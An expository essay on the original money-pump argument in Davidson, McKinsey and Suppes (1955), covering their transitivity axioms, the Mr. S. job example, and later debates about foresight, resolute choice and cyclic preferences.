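# The original money pump: Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) on intransitive preferences

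## The 1955 paper and its definition of rational preference

A money pump is a series of offers through which a person pays for something he could have kept for free. The first one in print takes up about a page of *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). In it, a Mr. S., whose preferences among three academic jobs run in a circle, pays his department head again and again to change the offer. Such arguments later became a standard tool of decision theory, the study of how people should choose given what they want and believe. The 1955 paper used the example more narrowly, to answer a doubt about one axiom in its definition of rational preference.

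The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey, all at Stanford University, thought that philosophers of value spent most of their effort asking what value is and what the word "good" means. They pointed out that physics had advanced without settling what matter is, and statistics without settling what "probable" means, and they expected value theory to do the same. They wanted it to provide formal criteria for rational choice, meaning conditions on how a person's preferences fit together, whatever those preferences are about. They took logic as their model, since a logician can show that someone's beliefs contradict each other without knowing which of them are true. They also compared themselves with Kant, who had looked for purely formal conditions of rationality, though they gave up his further hope of deriving particular values from them.

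### How the paper came about

Suppes arrived at Stanford in 1950, and Davidson and McKinsey followed in 1951. In *Memories of Donald Davidson* (2006), Suppes recalled that the three began discussing the philosophy of value while studying expected utility in game theory and economics. Much of the method came from McKinsey. In *Self-Profile* (1979), Suppes called McKinsey his "postdoctoral tutor" and said he had learned from him to state a theory as an explicit definition in terms of sets and relations.

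McKinsey read an early version of the paper at the University of California at Los Angeles on 23 May 1953 and died later that year. The Stanford Value Theory Project issued a fuller text as its first report, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1954), *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, on 10 February 1954. The journal version followed in April 1955, with a note that McKinsey had played a major part in the fundamental ideas but could not be held responsible for the faults of a final version he never saw.

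The title includes an "I" because Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes planned two more parts. In Part II they intended to analyse value principles and determine which sets of them are consistent, and in Part III to examine how the preferences of individuals could yield a ranking for a whole society. Neither part appeared in the form they had planned. Isaac (2013) suggests in *Donald Davidson and the Analytic Revolution in American Philosophy, 1940–1970* that McKinsey's death may have been the reason. Davidson and Suppes turned to measurement instead. In *A Philosopher as Psychologist*, Suppes describes the experiments they began in 1954 with Sidney Siegel, then a graduate student in psychology, in which they tried to separate how much people value an outcome from how likely they think it is.

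### The three axioms

The definition starts from a set K of options and two relations between them. "x P y" means that the person prefers x to y. "x E y" means that x and y are equivalent in preference: the person prefers neither and ranks them equally. The set and the two relations together form a "rational preference ranking" if they meet three axioms:

- **P1.** P is transitive: if x P y and y P z, then x P z.
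- **P2.** E is transitive: if x E y and y E z, then x E z.
- **P3.** For any x and y in K, exactly one of these holds: x P y, y P x, x E y.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes illustrated this with three forms of government: timocracy, oligarchy and democracy. The "at most one" part of P3 excludes a person who both prefers democracy to timocracy and ranks the two equally, which transitivity alone would allow. The "at least one" part is the condition now called completeness, which makes every pair in K comparable.

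Three options make three pairs, and each pair can be related in three ways, so 27 patterns satisfy P3. Thirteen of them are rational rankings: six without ties, six with one tie, and one in which all three options are equal. The other axioms exclude the remaining fourteen, which fall into three groups.

| Pattern | Example | Number | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle of preferences | timocracy P oligarchy, oligarchy P democracy, democracy P timocracy | 2 | P1 |
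| Two preferences in a row, then a tie | timocracy P oligarchy, oligarchy P democracy, timocracy E democracy | 6 | P1 |
| Two ties in a row, then a preference | timocracy E oligarchy, oligarchy E democracy, timocracy P democracy | 6 | P2 |

All fourteen patterns are intransitive, but only two are cyclic, so an argument against cyclic preferences may not apply to the other twelve. For this reason, Gustafsson (2022) treats cyclicity and intransitivity separately in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He first argues against cyclic preferences, and his later argument for transitivity requires completeness as a premise.

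P2 looks the most doubtful of the three. Suppose nobody can detect a difference in value between neighbouring options in a long row, although the first is clearly better than the last. It seems harsh to call a person irrational for failing to see such tiny differences. Davidson and colleagues replied that a man who believes each option equal in value to the next will make even trades down the row until he has exchanged the best option for the worst. P2 does not require him to say which neighbours differ in value, only to accept that some pair does. He can therefore fail to notice any difference between neighbours without violating P2, as long as he does not judge every pair equal.

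Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes presented their axioms only as necessary conditions for rational preference. Rankings of mountains by height and cars by price also satisfy the axioms, but neither has anything to do with value.

### What counts as a preference

The axioms do not specify what "prefers" means. An economist might treat a man's willingness to work longer for x than for y as conclusive evidence that x P y, while a psychologist might simply take his word for it. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes let the interpretation vary with the problem, but they saw a difficulty in equating a preference with a particular choice.

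Suppose Mr. S. picks job a over job b in the morning, b over c at noon and c over a in the evening. His ranking may have changed between choices, from a, b, c in the morning to b, c, a at noon and c, a, b in the evening. Each of these rankings is transitive and explains the choice he made at the time. If a preference is nothing more than a choice, then no sequence of choices could reveal a cycle, or even establish how someone ranks three options.

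So Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes thought it more plausible to treat preference as a disposition that characterises a person (or a firm, a family, a country) over a period of time. Choices are then evidence of the disposition. Mr. S.'s three choices are evidence that his preferences are intransitive, unless it turns out that he changed his mind about a and c after the first two.

The philosopher Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives a tighter definition of the same kind, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them. He admits that it needs some repair, since a person who is indifferent between two things still picks one. The 1955 definition is looser and leaves open whether introspection counts as evidence alongside behaviour. Under either definition, a circular run of choices doesn't prove that someone's preferences are cyclic, because a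 change of mind can always explain it. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely it is that his preferences stayed the same between choices.

### Changing tastes, and when two options are the same

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes thought that perhaps the most common objection to P1 was that a sensible person could hold x P y and y P z on one day, and z P x on another. They found it easy to answer. If a person's valuations change with time, x at the earlier time and x at the later time are different options, x₁ and x₂. The apparent circle becomes x₁ P y, y P z, z P x₂, which ranks four different options in order. They added that many other apparent exceptions can be handled similarly.

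Redescribing options makes apparent violations of P1 too easy to remove. If options can be distinguished by date, it is hard to see why they could not also be distinguished by the alternative rejected. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, and we describe each option by what the person turned down, or would have had to turn down, to get it. There are now six options, such as a-rather-than-b and b-rather-than-a, and each appears in only one of the three comparisons. But P1 applies only when the less preferred option in one comparison is the more preferred option in another. No set of pairwise choices, including Mr. S.'s, can then violate it. Following Broome, Levy concludes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that a constraint nobody can violate is empty.

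Banning all such redescription would be no better. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two fruits, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and the orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. His choices form a cycle, but few would call him irrational, because taking the big apple is greedy when it leaves the host the small one and harmless when it leaves the host the orange.

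Most of this debate has used Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome, yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains looks cultured. If "home" is split into two options, the cycle becomes a ranking, from most to least preferred: home-rather-than-Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home-rather-than-mountaineering. By P1, Maurice must now prefer home-rather-than-Rome to mountaineering. No choice could test that preference, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is no longer staying at home rather than going to Rome.

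Mamou describes two remedies from Broome. The first counts outcomes as distinct exactly when they differ in some way that could rationally justify preferring one of them. If looking cowardly is not a good reason for a preference, Maurice has only one "home" option and his preferences are still circular. The second lets him split options as finely as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. His preferences then violate the definition for a different reason. Applied to his ordering of four options, P1 gives home-rather-than-Rome P home-rather-than-mountaineering, but the requirement makes the two equivalent, and P3 rules out having both relations.

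Either way, someone has to decide which preferences are rational before transitivity can exclude anything. Broome (1993) made this point in *Can a Humean be moderate?* against the "moderate Humean", who holds that no single preference is irrational but that some patterns of preference are. A moderate Humean cannot accept either remedy, because both condemn certain individual preferences. Without one of them, Broome argued, she has to accept any pattern of choices.

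The argument also bears on the 1955 project, which was to find conditions of rationality in purely formal terms. The axioms remain formal, but applying them to an actual person requires a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, and no axiom supplies that judgement. Davidson and his co-authors partly answered this by leaving the interpretation of preference outside the formal theory. They noted that logic is in the same position, since nobody can call beliefs inconsistent before interpreting them. That seems fair as far as it goes, but it means that the formal theory alone cannot show that anyone, including Mr. S., is irrational.

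The philosopher James Dreier tried to let Maurice's own answer decide whether his preferences are rational. As Mamou reports the proposal, one asks Maurice to compare home-rather-than-Rome with mountaineering, a comparison that no choice could test. His preferences are rational if he would prefer home-rather-than-Rome because he cares what he is turning down, and irrational if he merely failed to notice the circle. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and is homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as defensible as Maurice's, but for her it is Rome that changes with the alternative, so she has no reason to give the answer Dreier is looking for. Dreier could widen the test to cover every such imaginary comparison, but that would demand a great deal of anyone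 who wants to count as rational. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the chooser, and that a separate theory is needed to determine which descriptions are legitimate.

Gustafsson stays closer to Broome. His rule treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. He departs from Broome's rule because a rational person might have to leave some very different outcomes unranked, neither preferring one nor holding them equal. Broome's rule would count such outcomes as the same, since no preference between them is rational. The two rules agree within a set that satisfies P3, because it contains no unranked pairs.

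Applied to Maurice, Gustafsson's rule replaces an untestable comparison with one that a choice could test. Maurice may reasonably care about whether he is a coward, and which holiday he rejected matters only as a sign of that. The relevant comparison is therefore between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, a choice he could actually face. If he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences form a real cycle. The same rule applies to dates. Someone who loses his taste for a piece of music can count a concert before the change and the same concert after it as two options, because he would enjoy only the first. For a man whose tastes have not changed, a professorship at ten o'clock and the same professorship at five past are a single option.

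## Mr. S. and the three jobs: two arguments against cyclic preferences

After dealing with changing tastes, Davidson and colleagues turned to what they called a more serious difficulty for P1. A cynical department head ("never mind what department") offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs:

- **a:** a full professorship paying $5,000
- **b:** an associate professorship paying $5,500
- **c:** an assistant professorship paying $6,000

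Mr. S. prefers a to b because a's greater prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and he prefers b to c for the same reason. But he prefers c to a, because the difference in salary between those two jobs is large enough to outweigh prestige. So a P b, b P c and c P a.

Each reason sounds sensible by itself, but together they don't fit any fixed rate of exchange between rank and money. If each step up in rank is worth more than $500 to him, two steps are worth more than $1,000, and he should prefer a to c. His preferences form a circle because he gives little weight to a $500 difference and a great deal to a $1,000 difference. In an everyday example from Gustafsson with the same structure, a coffee drinker can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so between cups one lump apart she takes the one with less sugar. She can taste a difference of two lumps, so between cups two lumps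 apart she takes the sweeter one. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Davidson and his co-authors granted that Mr. S.'s reasons might all be good, though they added that people can have good reasons for wrong judgements. But they denied that any reasons could justify holding all three preferences together. The page where they defend this claim contains two arguments, one about choosing and one about trading, though they may have meant to give only the first.

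### The argument from choice

The argument from choice has three premises:

1. An important function of a preference ranking is to serve as a basis for rational choice.
2. A rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other.
3. In a cycle, the chooser prefers some other option to each one.

If Mr. S. takes a, he would rather have c. If he takes c, he would rather have b, and if he takes b, he would rather have a. He therefore cannot choose rationally among the three jobs.

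So far the argument shows only that his choices are irrational. To show that his preferences are irrational too, it needs the further assumption that rational preferences always leave at least one rational choice open. Otherwise Mr. S. might be perfectly rational but in a situation where every option is wrong. Premise 1 points towards that assumption, though Davidson and colleagues introduced it only with the word "presumably". The argument involves no money and only one choice.

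### The argument from trades

Next comes the scene with the department head, an idea that a footnote credits to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The head, who has learned of Mr. S.'s preferences, remarks that Mr. S. prefers b to c and offers him the associate professorship "for a small consideration". Mr. S. slips him $25. The head then observes that Mr. S. prefers a to b, and Mr. S. hands over another $25 for the full professorship. As Mr. S. walks away, well satisfied, the head calls him back. The head has just realised that Mr. S. would rather have c than a, and says he can arrange that, "provided …".

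The text stops there, before any third payment. Levy quotes the scene in full and completes it as most later writers have, with the victim paying for a series of trades and ending up with what he had at the start. At $25 a trade, Mr. S. would be back at c with $75 less. The paper doesn't name this scheme. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 publication by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

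Completed in this way, the scene becomes an argument with rather more premises than the argument from choice:

1. Mr. S. keeps the same cyclic preferences throughout.
2. For each preference, some price is small enough that he still prefers the better job after paying it.
3. He accepts any trade that gives him something he prefers to what he holds. (He might not, if he saw the later offers coming or had resolved in advance to refuse them.)
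4. It is irrational to pay, knowingly, for what one could have kept for free.
5. If certain preferences would force a person into irrational conduct in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.

With the figures in the scene, premise 2 requires Mr. S. to prefer b less $25 to c, a less $50 to b less $25, and c less $75 to a less $50. This is plausible when the salaries differ by $500 or more. Gustafsson defends the premise in general by arguing that anyone who prefers x to y must prefer it by some margin, so they would still prefer x after some small enough loss. The premise excludes a man who prefers c to a but would never give up anything to get it. It is less secure for someone who cares only about things that come in smallest units, such as whole coins, since losing even one coin might outweigh the margin. Gustafsson handles that case by replacing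 the payment with a small chance of having to pay.

If Mr. S. didn't care about money, he could give it away without doing badly by his own standards, so the department head would have to ask him for something he did care about instead.

Premise 5 answers the objection that few people ever meet such a department head. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation he happens to be in. A critic could agree that it is foolish to pay $75 to end up back in the same job and still reject premise 5, by faulting the payments and not the preferences.

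### Which argument the scene supports

Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues intended the argument from trades, and he concluded in a 2013 article that their scene only illustrates the argument from choice. They introduced the scene as one "in which the point becomes obvious", and the point they had just made was that Mr. S. would prefer another job whichever he chose. On this reading, the sequence of offers is unnecessary, because the department head could put all three contracts on the desk and tell Mr. S. to pick one. It also doesn't matter whether Mr. S. could avoid the losses by foresight or resolve. Gustafsson credits the economist Gordon Tullock with a version of the argument from choice in 1964.

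The missing third payment fits Gustafsson's reading. The head's first offer makes sense only if Mr. S. already has c or would otherwise get it. By the time he turns to leave, he has spent $50 to exchange c for a, although he prefers c to a. That is enough to illustrate the argument from choice, which requires only that he end up with something he likes less than what he had. He won't have paid for something he could have kept until he buys c back.

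Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (that is, spread over time), replies that a cycle cannot show up in a single choice. If Mr. S. picks one contract from three, she argues, the choice itself settles which he likes best. He could pick a while preferring c only if he had revealed that preference in an earlier choice, and then there would be more than one choice. Piper acknowledges that this assumes the theory of revealed preference, on which choices show what a person prefers, and says that Davidson and his co-authors certainly did not reject that theory. But they leaned towards treating preferences as lasting dispositions. On that account, Mr. S. can have all three preferences when he sees the contracts, before he chooses anything, even though an observer would need several choices to discover the cycle.

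Levy's objection is harder to answer. He asks why preferences between pairs of jobs should determine what Mr. S. prefers when all three are available. Gustafsson had replied to a similar worry that it doesn't matter which job Mr. S. would pick, since the head can force him to pick one and he will prefer another whatever he picks. Levy points out that forcing Mr. S. to pick a job does not make him prefer another. The claim that he will prefer another rests on his pairwise preferences, which may not apply when he has all three options. Maurice, for example, might happily choose Rome if he were offered all three of his holidays at once.

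To close the gap, the argument needs a condition linking choices from larger and smaller sets. Levy suggests that Sen's property α would suffice. It requires that whatever a person picks from a set, he also picks from any subset that contains it. If Mr. S. picks a from the three jobs, α requires him to pick a when only a and c are available, but then he picks c. Picking b violates α because he chooses a over b, and picking c violates it because he chooses b over c. So nobody with circular pairwise choices can choose from all three and satisfy α. Levy sees no reason to impose such a condition on every rational person, because the other available options often properly affect what one wants.

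It is less clear that this helps Mr. S. A holiday at home may look cowardly compared with one alternative but not another, but an assistant professorship seems to be the same job whatever else the head offers. Levy thinks a person could still regard c differently when both a and b are available. Mr. S. would then have to explain why c is better than a until b becomes available, and his reasons about rank and salary don't explain that.

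The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou objects to premise 2 of the argument from choice. Someone who defends cyclic preferences already knows that a person who has them must choose one option even though he prefers another, but denies that this makes the choice irrational. An argument with the premise that all such choices are irrational therefore begs the question against the defender.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses another rule for choosing, the "uncovered-choice rule", which the political scientist Nicholas Miller first proposed for tournaments. An option x "covers" an option y if the chooser prefers x to y and also prefers x to everything he prefers y to. The rule forbids only covered options. In Mr. S.'s original cycle, no job covers another. He prefers c to a, for example, but he also prefers a to b and does not prefer c to b. He may therefore choose any of the three.

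In the completed scene, Mr. S. could reach four positions: c, b less $25, a less $50, and c less $75. He prefers c to c less $75. He prefers c less $75 only to a less $50, and he also prefers c to a less $50. So c covers c less $75, and nothing covers the other three. Under the rule, he may therefore stop after no payments, one or two, and the only forbidden outcome is that of the third payment, which the 1955 text leaves out. A more permissive rule from Thomas Schwartz, which Thoma also describes, allows that outcome too, because all four positions form one larger cycle.

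So a person can reject the argument from choice and still find something wrong with being pumped, as Andreou (2023) does in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*. She bases the money pump argument on the principle that one should avoid an option exactly like another available one except for a single disadvantage. Paying $75 to end up with c violates this principle, but taking a when c is available does not, since the two jobs differ in both rank and salary. Andreou also thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational, and that to avoid such an outcome, a person who has them must sometimes act against a preference. She accepts something close to premise 4 of the argument from trades but rejects the argument's conclusion.

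### Exploitation as a sign of inconsistency

The philosopher David Lewis offered another way to understand such arguments when writing about Dutch books, sets of bets that a person would accept singly but that together lose money whatever happens. In a passage Levy quotes, Lewis says the problem with being open to a Dutch book is having "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". He considers the danger of meeting someone who offers these bets beside the point, since "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and one can refuse to deal with them.

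Mr. S. would similarly value one exchange in opposite ways. He will pay to go from c to a if he goes through b, and he will also pay to go straight from a to c. On Lewis's reading, the $75 matters only as evidence of a conflict he would have even if he never met the department head. That would explain why the rarity of money pumps doesn't weaken the argument, and it would give premise 5 some support. But Mr. S. never judges a better than c when he compares the two directly. He contradicts himself only if preferring a to b and b to c commits him to preferring a to c, which is P1, the axiom in dispute. Lewis's reading therefore explains why exploitability would matter if cyclic preferences were inconsistent, but it gives no independent reason to believe that they are.

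### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Suppose Mr. S. still prefers a to b and b to c, but ranks a and c equally. This violates P1, which requires a P c, yet he can now choose a without preferring anything else to it. Davidson and colleagues first stated their rule for rational choice as selecting the option preferred to all others, with an exception for several equivalent options to which none is preferred. Under that wording a doesn't qualify, because he doesn't prefer it to c, and c doesn't share its position because he prefers b to c. But their summary of the rule, "an alternative to which none is preferred", allows a, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with choosing it.

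The department head can't complete the pump with payments alone either, because Mr. S. pays $25 for b and $25 for a but won't pay to go from a to c. The "equal swaps" with which Davidson and colleagues defended P2 suggest a solution. If Mr. S. then accepts an even swap of a for c, he is back at c with $50 less. The method also works with two ties and one preference, as in a E b, b E c and a P c. Mr. S. starts with a, swaps it for b and then for c, and pays to get a back.

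This requires Mr. S. to be willing to swap options he ranks equally. The 1955 paper assumes he is, but he has no more reason to accept such a swap than to refuse it. If he refuses, he keeps a.

The head could return $5 of the $50 to encourage Mr. S. and still leave him $45 poorer. But this assumes that a small improvement to one of two equal options makes it preferred. Gustafsson, who uses a similar device, admits that this assumption is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that someone who stays indifferent despite small payments can be exploited by a different money pump, which he designed for people who cannot rank two options at all.

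In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a repair that needs no trades between equals and no tie-breaking payments. It replaces the jobs with lottery tickets whose prizes are jobs. Suppose a roulette wheel must stop on red, blue or green, and each colour has some chance of coming up:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | a | b | c |
| L2 | b | c | a |
| L3 | c | a | b |

Given a P b, b P c and a E c, L1 gives Mr. S. a job he prefers to the one from L2 on red (a over b) and on blue (b over c). On green the prizes are c and a, which he ranks equally. L1 is never worse and sometimes better, so by a principle of dominance he should prefer it to L2. The same reasoning gives L2 P L3 and L3 P L1. He now has a full cycle of preferences among the tickets, and the department head can charge him for every trade. The repair also works with two ties and one preference. Gustafsson argues that the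 repair does not assume its conclusion, because the usual counterexamples to transitivity are not counterexamples to dominance.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but finds two limits on its use. First, the chances that matter are those the victim believes in. He may distrust the wheel and think that red cannot come up. Mongin considers a cycle with two ties and one preference, where each link depends on a single colour, so ruling out red breaks the cycle. A cycle with two preferences and one tie survives if Mr. S. rules out any one colour, because each link depends on two.

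Mongin's second point applies to both patterns. A person's preferences among the prizes may depend on which event occurs. Mongin imagines a rock climber choosing among three Alpine peaks without knowing how fit he will be in a year. If he is in excellent condition, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if he is in mediocre condition, equally horrendous. If he is in fair condition, he prefers the highest peak to the lowest but is indifferent between the middle peak and either of the others. Bets on his condition therefore give him at most one strict preference, but a cycle of three tickets needs three. Betting on a roulette wheel doesn't remove the problem, because he remains uncertain about his fitness whichever colour comes up. Mongin concludes that the repair is valid but does not cover every case.

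Gustafsson later defined an outcome as a description of everything the person cares about. On that definition, the climber's fitness is part of each option, and the preferences to test are those among climbs in fair condition. But a bet on the wheel would then need to offer "the highest peak, in fair condition" as a prize however fit the climber turned out to be, and nobody can offer him that.

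## Can someone who sees the trades coming avoid the loss?

The department head profits only if Mr. S. accepts each offer without considering what the next one will be. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the victim "need not act as if he wore blinders", a remark that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz quotes in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). A man may be willing to pay $25 for each of three exchanges taken singly, but not $75 for all three, because the value of one exchange can depend on the others. Once he notices where the offers lead, he can turn the next one down.

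Rabinowicz accepts that the objection defeats the usual version of the pump. Someone who knows more than we do can profit from us no matter how rational we are, so losing money out of ignorance is no evidence against anyone's preferences. A pump meant to expose a fault in Mr. S. has to work even after the department head has told him the whole scheme.

### Reasoning back from the last offer

Later writers usually simplify the 1955 example. In the simplified version, Mr. S. starts with a, the full professorship. The head will offer him c for a, then b for c, and then a for b at a small price. If Mr. S. refuses an offer, the head makes no more. The full professorship less the payment is called a−. The price is small enough that Mr. S. prefers a− to b. He also prefers c to a−, since he prefers c to a.

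Knowing the list of offers doesn't protect Mr. S. unless he also predicts his own choices. Suppose he applies the uncovered-choice rule to the four possible outcomes, which allows a, b and c but not a−. He may then plan to finish with b, so he accepts the first two trades. But when the third offer comes, only b and a− are left, and he prefers a−, so he trades again. Gustafsson calls this "naive" choice, because Mr. S. never considered whether he would keep to the plan.

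Backward induction corrects the mistake. At the third offer Mr. S. would choose a− over b. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with a−, so he would refuse it and keep c. This means that accepting the first offer leaves him with c, which he prefers to the a he started with, so he makes only that trade and pays nothing.

Rabinowicz shows that foresight prevents the loss in any pump of this kind, however long the cycle. If refusing a trade ends the offers, a person who correctly predicts his own choices will make the first trade only if he expects to end up with something he prefers to what he already has.

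### An exploiter who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but two years later he found a version that works even on someone who foresees the trades. In this version, the department head makes offers in three rounds and repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses.

In the last round, Mr. S. accepts whatever the head offers, since he always prefers it to what he holds. In the second round he holds either c or a. If he holds c, he ends up with a− by accepting b and with b by refusing, so he accepts. If he still holds a, he ends up with b by accepting c and with c by refusing, so he also accepts. In the first round, then, accepting leads to a− and refusing leads to b. He prefers a−, so he makes all three trades and pays for the job he started with. Refusing no longer lets him keep what he has and only leaves him one step further back in the cycle when the offers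 end.

The weak point is the prediction about what Mr. S. would do after refusing the first offer. If the argument is right, that refusal is irrational, so if he ever made it, he would have some reason to doubt that he would choose rationally afterwards. He can have the same doubt about what he would do after other moves. Suppose he expects that if he accepted the first trade, he would then foolishly refuse b twice and be stuck with c. Refusing the first trade leads to b, which he prefers to c, so refusing is now rational and accepting is irrational. The foolish refusals he expects would therefore come only after an irrational act. His expectations are consistent, and he never pays.

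Rabinowicz thought that in a short series of trades, a person firmly committed to backward induction could explain away one lapse as an isolated mistake. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), replies that someone less sure of himself might lose confidence after only one lapse, and that two in a row would look like more than a coincidence.

### Asking for the payment first

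In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) remove the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. Mr. S. again starts with a, but now the series ends if he accepts an offer and continues if he refuses it.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a small sum to keep a | He has a− | The head makes offer 2 |
| 2. Exchange a for b | He has b | The head makes offer 3 |
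| 3. Exchange a for c | He has c | He has a |

At offer 3 he would take c, because he prefers it to a. Refusing offer 2 would therefore leave him with c, and he prefers b to c, so he would take b. Refusing offer 1 would therefore leave him with b, and he prefers a− to b, so he accepts offer 1 and pays immediately. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept a without paying.

The argument assumes that he trusts himself to stay rational, but only as long as he has done nothing irrational. Suppose that refusing offer 1 is rational. Then he reaches offer 2 still rational and still confident of remaining so. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, he would reach offer 3 in the same condition and take c. But he prefers b to c, so refusing offer 2 is not rational, and he would take b. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to b when he could have had a−, which he prefers, so refusing offer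 1 is not rational either. The proof works because every move that backward induction recommends here ends the sequence of choices. With repeated offers, accepting the first trade leads to more choices, so the proof fails.

The pump also works on longer cycles, with one more offer for each extra option. It surprised Rabinowicz, one of its inventors. In 2001 he had described a similar series of offers in which a person with cyclic preferences passes up a free bonus, but he had maintained that no scheme for taking someone's money could have this form.

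Mr. S. in effect pays to stop himself from taking b. That seems sensible given what he expects to do next, and some critics have concluded that the payment is not a sign of irrationality, because he cannot make his later self refuse twice and so never had the option of keeping a for free. Gustafsson agrees about the payment but criticizes the preferences, pointing out that their circularity prevents Mr. S. from keeping a for free.

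This pump also avoids Levy's objection to the argument from choice, which is that preferences between pairs of jobs may not settle what Mr. S. wants when all three are available. Once he has predicted his later choices, each decision is between two outcomes. But the pump argument assumes that only the outcomes he could still reach matter at each offer, and defenders of cyclic preferences have mostly attacked that assumption.

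Dougherty had tried to do without self-prediction. His character Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Whatever she does about the other two trades, she prefers accepting the first to refusing it, because she ends up with one more pint of strawberry, one fewer of vanilla and only slightly less money. The same is true of the other two trades, so she accepts all three and ends up with the pints she started with and less money.

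Dougherty acknowledges two limits to the argument. First, Jones's preferences between flavours must not depend on how much ice cream she has, and the argument does not apply to options that cannot be divided into units, such as Mr. S.'s jobs. Second, her decisions must not influence one another. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare three refusals with three acceptances, and refuse. Dougherty thinks this second condition is met if her preferences stay fixed and she chooses only on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that an early mistake might still corrupt her so much that she turns trades down precisely because she prefers to accept them.

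### Sticking to a plan

Mr. S. could still keep a without paying if he resolved to refuse all three offers and then did so. The philosopher Edward McClennen recommended this approach, called resolute choice, in which a person considers the outcomes he could reach, adopts a plan that leads to a good one, and carries it out. The difficulty comes at the third offer of the upfront pump, where Mr. S. has to turn down c and keep a.

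Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how Mr. S. might avoid the loss, and rejects all of them as defences of cyclic preferences. In the simplest, Mr. S. still prefers c to a but refuses c because he planned to. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against a preference that already takes account of everything one cares about. A defender can reply that the plan benefits Mr. S., because without it he would have paid and ended up with a− instead of a. Gustafsson agrees that this is a good reason to adopt the plan, but says it no longer applies at the third offer, when Mr. S. is choosing between a and c.

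McClennen also suggested that a commitment changes what a person prefers, so that after resolving to keep a, Mr. S. no longer wants c. But then Mr. S. has saved his money by giving up his cyclic preferences. Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He takes the same view of an experimental finding that people do not let others pump them indefinitely, since people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned the argument's lesson.

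Perhaps the resolution leaves Mr. S. unable to accept c, as the ropes held Odysseus to the mast. Gustafsson replies that tying oneself up is an extra option, which the original series of offers did not include. If it were included, it could have drawbacks serious enough to make it unattractive. Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolute choice on this point. He says a resolute person still faces a real decision at each step, rather than acting like a robot, so resolve need not change the problem.

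Mr. S. might instead care about keeping to his plans, or about not paying for what he could have had for free. McClennen at one point described such a concern as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson thinks it should be included in the description of the outcomes, like everything else Mr. S. cares about. The third offer is then a choice between "a, having kept to the plan" and "c, having broken it", and Mr. S. may well prefer the first. Gustafsson objects that adopting a plan does not by itself give anyone a reason to follow it, and that a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost. He admits that this limits what a rational person may care about and so departs from a purely formal theory. Davidson and his co-authors would have considered that a serious drawback.

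On the last and mildest account, Mr. S. follows his plan unless he prefers to depart from it. This does not help him here, because he prefers c to a and so prefers to depart.

If Mr. S.'s preferences stay cyclic, and having a plan gives him no reason of its own to follow it, he can avoid the loss only by acting against a preference. Andreou thinks that a person with cyclic preferences must sometimes do that. Gustafsson cannot refute her by pointing to a loss, because a resolute Mr. S. doesn't suffer one. Gustafsson has to rely on the principle that choosing the less preferred of two options is irrational, which is plausible, but Andreou denies it.

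### Avoiding moves that could end badly

In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence, called self-regulation. A person who follows it avoids, where possible, any move after which his own rational choices might lead to an outcome he would have rejected in a direct choice among all the outcomes. Mr. S. would reject a− in such a choice under the uncovered-choice rule, because a is available and costs nothing. So he refuses the first offer in the upfront pump, goes on to take b, and pays nothing.

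Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies, because Mr. S. expected to get b if he refused, and he preferred a− to b. Ahmed answers that self-regulation at least prevents the exploitation, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because the question is whether the preferences are rational. That position is awkward for a defender of money pumps. If Mr. S. keeps his money, the only remaining complaint is that he passed over the outcome he preferred of the two he predicted, and Ahmed's rule tells him to do so.

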